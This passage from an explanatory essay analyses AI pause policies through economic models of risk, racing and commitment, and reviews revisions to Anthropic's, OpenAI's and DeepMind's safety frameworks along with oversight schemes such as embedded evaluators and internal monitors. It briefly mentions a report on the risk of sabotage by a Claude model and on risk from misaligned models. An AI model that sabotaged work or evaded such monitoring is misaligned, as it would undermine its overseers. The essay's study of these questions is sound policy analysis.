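A simpler option is a 12-month pause, after which the company returns to its usual 5 percent safety share. This option must meet three conditions: the hazard did not exceed the ceiling before the pause, the current model is safe enough to keep during it, and the pause builds enough protection for every later model. Gan checks these conditions for the case in the last row of the previous table, where safety research becomes more productive and half of the knowledge loses its value.

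| Ceiling on monthly hazard | Chance of catastrophe in a month at the ceiling | Start dates that work | Best start that works | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 5% | None | – | – |
| 0.15 | 14% | Months 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 43.2 points |
| 0.30 | 26% | Months 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 | 47.9 points |
| 0.50 | 39% | Months 0 to 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 47.9 points |

At the original ceiling, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, nearly three times the lead. At a ceiling of 0.15, the pause has to start late because knowledge from an earlier pause would lose too much of its value before the final models arrive. But if the company waits beyond month 15.8, it will already have exceeded the ceiling.

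This kind of pause can meet only ceilings that are far too high, since no regulator should accept a 14 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month. The plan with 12 months of safety research could meet the original ceiling because the company kept most of its compute in safety research after the pause. If later models need that much protection, returning to normal after the pause is a mistake, whenever the company paused.

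### When safety research achieves nothing

If safety research provides no protection at all, a company that slows down only spends longer with each dangerous model. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and requires 25 percent for safety. In this case, the rule lengthens the period from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes the company use models at least 21 months old for its AI research raises the chance by 16.8 points, because it adds most of the delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

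An early pause can still lower the risk. The company waits while its model is fairly safe and its compute keeps growing, then moves through the dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard but later avoids 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. The benefit disappears if the pause starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 percentage points.

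This is the opposite of the usual worry about compute that builds up during a pause. The result depends on Gan's assumption that taking a step twice as fast does not make that step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show what happens without this assumption. If the hazard per month rises with the speed of progress to the power ζ, then the total step hazard over a given range of technology is proportional to

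speed^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 1, as Gan assumes, speed makes no difference to the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total.

With ζ at 2 and Gan's other numbers unchanged, the faster progress after the pause would add about 0.29 of step hazard. That is more than the pause removes, so the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 78 percent. Two rushed steps could well be more dangerous than two slow ones, since staff would have less time to understand the first before taking the second. It would therefore be unwise to pause while compute builds up and then let the company go as fast as it can.

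### How the rules compare

Gan also compares several rules for slowing down, most of them based on the AI Futures Project's proposals. A risk ceiling limits the hazard and lets the delay grow if safety research is less productive than assumed. The ceiling delays progress by 25 months at half the assumed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. Under a fixed division of compute, the dates are set and the risk varies instead.

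In the next table, Gan adjusts every rule to use exactly the 12-month lead, except the last, which causes no delay. The figures show how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A minus sign means the risk rises.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Three times as productive by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for safety and customers | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
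| Pause, with capability-research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 |
| Pause, with all compute for customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 |
| Old models only for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 |
| More compute for safety, taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 35.9 |

The ceiling does badly in the first column because the company reaches it only after month 13. Until then the company does its usual small amount of safety research, and afterwards it has to spend many extra months with dangerous models. This is not a fair test of the ceiling, because Gan did not look for the best way to comply with it. A company that expected to reach the ceiling could increase its safety research much earlier.

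Pausing and giving all compute to customers is easy to inspect but gives up most of the benefit. Moving compute from customers to safety research lowers the risk by 29 points without slowing progress, so a company can do it without a lead over its rivals. This rule is the most attractive for a company unwilling to risk falling behind, though its customers would lose some service.

### Whether faster progress is safer in the long run

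Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same accounting to the whole future of civilisation. If danger depends only on the current level of technology, faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous level, so total risk falls or stays the same. Stopping forever at a level with any constant danger makes catastrophe certain eventually. They also argue that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the yearly risk may rise at first and then fall.

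Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the conclusion more strongly in the abstract of a December 2025 version of the paper, where they write that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), took this work to mean that pausing "merely increases exposure time".

That goes too far, because the result about stopping forever does not apply to a one-year pause. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and avoiding ten years of that risk raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 percent by only 0.7 points. With those numbers, an extra year of waiting would lower the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a point. A pause that made AI even slightly safer could easily make up for that loss.

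The argument for speed also assumes that protection improves as technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve over time regardless of technological progress. Speeding up technology can then make catastrophe certain where survival was possible. Safety knowledge in Gan's model is closer to this counterexample, because researchers need time to build it. Whether AI companies should slow down therefore depends largely on whether protection comes from time spent on safety research or from technological progress in general.

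Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. They favour measures that target particular dangers without slowing overall progress much. A pause at a few AI companies could fit this description if it were short and the companies used it for safety research.

### What the model leaves out

Gan assumes that companies obey the rules and that inspectors can measure the hazard and tell safety research from capability research. For the main results, Gan also assumes that safety research does not make models more capable. If a fifth of the compute for safety research also advanced capabilities, the ceiling would raise the chance of catastrophe by 23.9 percentage points instead of lowering it by 10.5. The benefit of minimum compute shares would not change.

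The model represents the rival only through a fixed 12-month lead. A real rival might speed up, slow down in return or steal the leader's models. Gan studies races and international agreements in separate papers. The model also assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every rule, but a company might buy more chips to get around a limit on the share of compute it can use for research.

Gan's main results exclude any danger after AI surpasses the best experts. Gan also checks two versions in which some danger continues, and early safety research still helps in both. Gan's model omits deaths that advanced AI might have prevented during the delay, which Bostrom's model includes.

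Finally, Gan's regulator has to commit to a rule without knowing how productive safety research is. A real regulator could order a short pause, see how much progress researchers made, and then extend or end the pause. This would add the quasi-option value that Gan's model leaves out, but only if someone could measure how much safer the next AI model had become.

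## How rivals change the value of waiting

If only one developer can take a step, it can usually wait a month and still take it. If a rival can take the same step, the rival may act first, which economists call *pre-emption*. In the worked example, if losing the opportunity is worth zero, the developer should wait unless the chance of losing it is above 53 percent. But a rival's step could cause the same disaster. If the developer would lose 500 whoever caused it, being beaten is worth −47.5, and the developer should act at once if the rival has more than a 34 percent chance of moving first.

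Pre-emption can also prompt further pre-emption. A developer that expects its rival to act in June will want to act in May, and a rival that foresees this will want to act in April.

### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, uses this logic to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI development despite the uncertainty, when option theory would normally tell them to wait. Two countries can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability π it is safe, and the country that deployed it wins a prize worth V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both lose D. The leader's expected payoff is

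πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

−(1 − π)D.

A country would suffer the same loss from a disaster whether it leads or follows, so the loss cancels when it compares the two. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V exceeds I/π, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.9 and D is 500. Each country would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 11, but deploying has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 67. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a prize of 50, for example, leading is worth −15 and following −50, so a country that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 122 but leaves the lower one at 11, so greater danger widens the region without slowing the race.

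Countries can race even faster to deploy AI if each thinks its own would be safer. A country that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success and its rival has an 80 percent chance would deploy first even if winning brought no other benefit, because doing so seems to lower everyone's risk.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race by itself. This is slightly too strong, because if an accident lowered both countries' estimates of π from 90 to 50 percent, the prize needed to start the race would rise from 11 to 20. Still, that is a small change for such alarming news.

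Someone who counted both countries' losses would deploy only for a prize above 122. Tan shows that each country would use the same threshold if it had to pay an extra 2D, or 1,000, for deploying an unsafe AGI. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so Tan wants countries to post it beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that no country could post twice the value of everything at risk. But the deposit could be much smaller, 100 in this example, because the leader would be certain to lose it by deploying without a certificate, while the formula's penalty applies only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. The harder problem is that no authority can make the United States or China pay.

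Sharing the prize works too. If the follower received 45 percent of it, neither country would race to deploy for less than 122.

### Does everyone lose equally?

The cancellation requires that a country suffers equally whoever causes the disaster. This assumption fits human extinction well but many smaller disasters poorly. For example, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks, while its rivals did not. If causing the disaster means a loss of 600 for the leader and only 500 for the follower, the prize needed to start the race doubles from 11 to 22.

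Tan also assumes that if one country holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. A rival that is some way behind would deploy later, and could use the time to make its system safer. If its chance of success were 95 percent by then, following would be worth −25 instead of −50, and the leader should hold back unless the prize exceeds 39. If D doubles, that threshold rises to 67. Greater danger again discourages the leader from deploying, because holding back now reduces the risk.

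If neither country ever deploys, each gets zero, which is better than the −15 from leading when the prize is 50. Each deploys only because it expects the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that cooperation is a workable alternative and that the winner of a race might not gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, the prize is smaller than Tan assumes and racing is a worse bet for both countries.

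### Races that danger slows down

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), greater danger favours caution. They model two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Nothing can go wrong while the most capable AI model stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, the firms face a constant or rising risk of a disaster that ends both their profits.

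Suppose that, at top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 percent. Safety knowledge advances half as fast. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow by an extra 5 percentage points a year. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 10 points. If the risk beyond the safe level is constant, the results are:

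| Yearly risk beyond the safe level | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 10% | Keeping pace with safety, but not an all-out race |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier because firms then gain less by racing. If safety knowledge advanced at three-quarters of the firms' top speed, both limits of the range would halve.

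Fudenberg and Koh's results differ from Tan's because a leader that slows down in their model makes everyone safer, at least until its rival catches up. In Tan's model, the rival immediately creates the same danger. But even Fudenberg and Koh's cautious firms race if capabilities are already far beyond the safe level, because safety would take too long to catch up. Firms that hope to cooperate therefore need to start early.

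Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In the example, with a 6 percent risk and profits discounted at 12 percent a year, the firms can keep pace with safety only if each sees the other's progress within about three years. At a 5.5 percent risk, the limit is about a year and a half. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could help firms see each other's progress sooner.

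Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes the resulting AGI more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda gives the same reason as Tan: a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

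Unlike Tan, they find that if one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety, its rivals have less need for speed and slow down too. The commitment has to be credible because the firms in this model choose only once and, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, can't watch what another does and respond.

Their results also complicate the case for limiting compute. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A general limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. A cap on only capability research should avoid this problem, since it leaves compute for safety.

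None of these models uses data on how AI companies respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to the industry today, in which companies release AI models every few months and can react to what their rivals do. Tan's model better describes a final step after which nobody could challenge the winner.

### Five steps to a coordinated pause

Anthropic pointed to its competitors when it dropped its general promise to pause. Alaga and Schuett had proposed a way around this problem in 2023:

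1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models.
3. Other developers are told about the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds protections.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

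During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, or a law.

Deciding which models are "similar" is one practical obstacle. Alaga and Schuett list architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria but do not choose among them. A narrow definition would let a rival with a weaker model keep working until it caught up, while a broad one could stop harmless projects across the industry. Alaga and Schuett also do not specify how bad a test result has to be to count as a failure.

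Companies have a reason to skip the tests or hide a bad result, so somebody has to check. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving an auditor the right to read documents and interview staff. They also relay advice that developers avoid promising release dates and plan other uses for their chips in case of a pause.

Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as the legal obstacle. A promise by several companies to withhold products could look like a cartel, even if its purpose was safety. They think that having a third party pass on the warnings could ease some of these concerns. A law requiring the pause would be a stronger solution because companies would not have to agree among themselves, but it would bind only companies within its jurisdiction.

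### How long a leader can pause alone

A leader does not need an agreement for a short pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival to the earlier numerical model. The follower is six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, by picking up the leader's methods. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy. If its own research adds a to its capability each month and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap G, it catches up after

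ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. This formula keeps the follower's own research at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, research also accelerates, and diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The leader can then pause for 12 months, twice its six-month lead. A follower that made the same initial progress without copying anything would catch up in six.

Gan calculated the 81 percent figure for diffusion from the AI Futures Project's six-month lead and 12-month pause, rather than measuring it. The result still shows that a leader can take a long pause without falling behind only if its rival depends heavily on copying. It also suggests that better security could allow a longer pause. Halving the rate of diffusion extends the longest such pause to 15.2 months, compared with 13.4 months from halving the growth of the follower's research capacity.

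In Gan's main case, the leader could pause for 36 months, be caught by the follower, and still finish first, because the follower's own research is so much slower. The 12-month limit therefore matters only if even a temporary lead for the follower is dangerous.

How the leader slows down matters too. With a rival racing at full speed, Gan's risk ceiling raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and a rule allowing only old models to do AI research raises it to 87 percent. Both rules make the leader's own AI safer, but they slow the leader down late, which gives the rival time to develop equally dangerous models with less safety research.

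### Why an agreement gets harder to enforce

A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent from the leader pausing alone. The main benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A 36-month joint pause lowers the chance to 2.3 percent. But Gan assumes that the first country to finish somehow also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without this assumption, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

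Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips. Its breakout time is shorter even though neither country's models have improved, which gives inspectors less time to catch it.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the race resumes. A country therefore gains nothing from cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least

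(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent.

Inspections also cost money, so the countries will pay for them only while the agreement, minus this cost, is worth more than the 1.0 they would get from racing.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
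| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The required detection rate doubles in two years, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering cheating, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. For comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040.

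These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the reason the window shrinks does not. One remedy would be for the agreement to stop the growth of compute as well as capability research, which would keep the time needed to catch up at 12 months.

A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent would require a detection rate of 0.19 a month from the start, more than three times the rate the countries would be willing to pay for. Governments that fear a reckless rival would want much stricter inspections than Gan's minimum.

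Agreements are also harder between near equals. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's standard inspection cost, no agreement between the two could begin.

The payoffs above assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in an open race. The rest of Gan's model assumes 80 percent, and at that risk a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than resume the race. The follower would know this, so the threat to resume would not deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat believable, but the agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Countries that fear a race this much need some other penalty for cheating.

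## Whether promises to pause are kept

Like a country's threat to resume a race, a company's promise to pause works only if others believe the company will still want to keep it when the time comes.

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. A plan is time-inconsistent if it looks best in advance but the same decision-maker would later prefer to drop it, despite having learned nothing new. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in 1977. A government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But once enough people live on the plain, the government will want to protect them. People expect this, so they build there anyway.

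Suppose a pause costs an AI developer 30 while it lasts and later avoids an expected loss of 50. The developer gives anything in the future half the weight it would have today. A year ahead, both figures are in the future, so it compares 15 with 25 and promises to pause. When the trigger fires, the cost is immediate but the avoided loss is still in the future. Although the danger is what the developer expected, it now compares 30 with 25 and does not pause.

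A company can also benefit from a promise to pause before it has to keep it. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Once they have joined, the company needs the promise less, and its main reason to keep it is fear for its reputation.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its protections fell behind its models' capabilities. It grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, and a model that reached the next capability level needed the next set of protections. A year later, Anthropic still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate protections were in place.

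Anthropic's policy always included an exception, which GovAI traces through the versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, led the rewrite. GovAI's summary that Anthropic "dropped its pause commitment" is right about the general promise, but an appendix keeps two narrower promises to delay, which apply to models past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

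| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
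| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, with weak protections | No promise to delay |

Anthropic is probably in the case described in the last row, which the appendix leaves out. Amodei himself says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for very capable models.

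Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it stated explicitly that it could still pause in any circumstances, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. By July, in version 3.4, it had promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in those reports. But it had also narrowed its promise to share unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance in version 3.0 to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December.

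### Changes made close to the line

Anthropic changed some of its commitments just before the old wording might have constrained it. On 14 May 2025, the company amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

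On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. (Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.)

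The replacement threshold also changed. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In version 3.4, progress has to double compared with the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. According to Zinner, the company was fairly confident that a speedup in 2025 came from causes other than AI. If so, the newer wording makes the threshold harder to meet. It also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met based on progress it only expects, as it did in November.

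The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons became harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model now has to be able to replace a world-leading specialist, rather than "significantly help" a team that already has experts. But the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19.

None of this proves that self-interest drove the changes. As a company approaches a threshold, it also learns whether it set the threshold in the right place. But small differences in judgement can then decide whether the threshold counts as crossed. In August, Anthropic reported that AI research was speeding up by less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July, so this was a close call rather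 than an obvious evasion.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It also doubted that one company could build the protections its higher levels required, citing as an example a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company says it could have made the higher levels easy to meet by defining them loosely, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

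Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the new policy for GovAI, disliked it at first but came round to it. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They had already thought a real pause unlikely. They prefer dropping the promise openly to using the exception, because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

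Their list leaves out a fourth option, making the promise harder to escape. They do suggest small steps in that direction, such as a minimum budget for safety goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. They also point out that under the old promise, a company that stopped its own work would have shown that it took the danger seriously, which might have moved governments to act. Reporting high risk while carrying on will not have the same effect.

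In a narrow sense, Anthropic did not break its promise. It changed the policy before it had publicly declared that any model required a pause, and it said that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals continued, had not yet arisen. It had also kept the less burdensome part of its commitment by adding the protections for Claude Opus 4 at what it calls reasonable cost.

The complaint from people who trusted the promise is still fair. Many of them thought it was binding, and GovAI's analysis faults Anthropic for not correcting them. A company that gains recruits and goodwill from a promise should tell people if the promise is weaker than they think. Distrust of Anthropic goes well beyond this episode. The day before it sold shares to the public in November, critics published a statement about its risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people have signed according to Hiscott and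 Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. (Their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement.)

### New information or a convenient excuse

Anthropic's best defence comes from option theory. A rule that can't be changed prevents people from responding to new information, just as building on wild land does. People who wrote thresholds in 2023, when models were mostly chatbots, were bound to get some of them wrong.

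How much this is worth depends on how honestly the developer uses its freedom. Take the pause that costs 30 and avoids an expected loss of 50, a net gain of 20. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the threshold is in the wrong place, so that pausing would waste the 30. An unchangeable rule is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10.

A developer that cancels only the useless pauses does better, because its revisable rule is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16. If it also persuades itself to cancel a share x of the useful pauses, the revisable rule is worth 16(1 − x), which is less than the unchangeable rule is worth once x is above 37.5 percent.

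Option theory supports changing a rule in response to news about the danger or about what a pause would achieve, but not dropping it because an expected drawback has arrived. By this standard, Anthropic's reasons for removing its general promise to pause are mixed. Competition was not new, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. But it had hoped that governments would have joined in by the time it reached the higher thresholds, and it learned that they were moving slowly. It also learned that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. These discoveries justify changing how the company decides when to pause, and perhaps for how long, more clearly than they justify removing the general promise.

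A slower procedure for changing the policy would keep most of the benefits of both kinds of rule. At present, the board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, and Anthropic can publish it on the day it takes effect. If changes that weaken the policy took effect only after six months, or needed the trust's consent, the company could still correct its mistakes but could not so easily remove a threshold that its next model was about to cross.

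Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed some of its work anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it also postponed pretraining its next model, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. These sacrifices show that one company can sometimes delay work despite competition. But Anthropic did not halt development, and Amodei still opposes doing so. No published trigger required the delays, so Anthropic could have carried on without breaking a rule.

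### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's 2025 framework still contains its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold, but OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

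The duty to announce the change is a good condition because it makes it harder for OpenAI to back out of its promise quietly. The judgement about overall risk is a weaker condition because the more dangerous the rival's model already is, the more easily OpenAI can argue that its own adds little risk.

Google DeepMind's promises were looser from the start. In its first framework in 2024, it said that if protections were not ready in time, it would pause further deployment or development or take other steps, such as developing more precise tests. In February 2025, it described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position a year later and was criticized more for it, largely because its earlier promises had been stronger.

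### What could hold a company to its word

The law can make some promises enforceable. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it is less likely to be penalized for withdrawing a promise than for breaking one. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework to meet such laws, so breaking a promise in its scaling policy would not necessarily be illegal. The European Union's AI Act goes further in letting the European Commission order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but this would not stop a training run in the United States.

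Securities law gives AI companies a strong reason to be candid when they sell shares, because a company that misleads investors in a filing can face lawsuits. Anthropic declared in the filing for its share sale that it had met its automated-research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. An earlier draft had warned that the company might notice an acceleration only after it had happened, and a week later the company added that this had already occurred. The risk of lawsuits doesn't give a company a reason to pause, however, and investors may well prefer that it doesn't pause.

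Liability for harm gives a company a reason to be careful even where no specific rule applies. Mowshowitz considers it vital but not enough by itself, because the incentives are misaligned. No company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Congress could override state AI laws, but Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. They can find out whether the company is applying its own policy, including to unreleased models. Anthropic has committed to having them. For its review of the August risk report, METR saw a private version and other confidential data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. This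 is a sensible compromise, but it leaves a large gap, because Anthropic based its November declaration on what it expects from future models and redacted, among other things, forecasts for those models.

Evaluators have no power to stop a training run. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is heavily redacted. The company or its trust decides whether both conditions are met. Reviewers can publish their disagreement, but the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still decide what happens.

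The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* covers more companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as deployment.
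2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

If companies follow the accord, it could prevent failures like the one before the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI had monitors but did not run them on the relevant tests. It also covers training, which many rules about releases do not cover. But it is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding while saying that AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers sets a capability threshold or requires a pause, so a company could pass every audit without a rule about when to stop. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. A law would make the audits enforceable, but legislators would still have to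 add a rule about when to stop.
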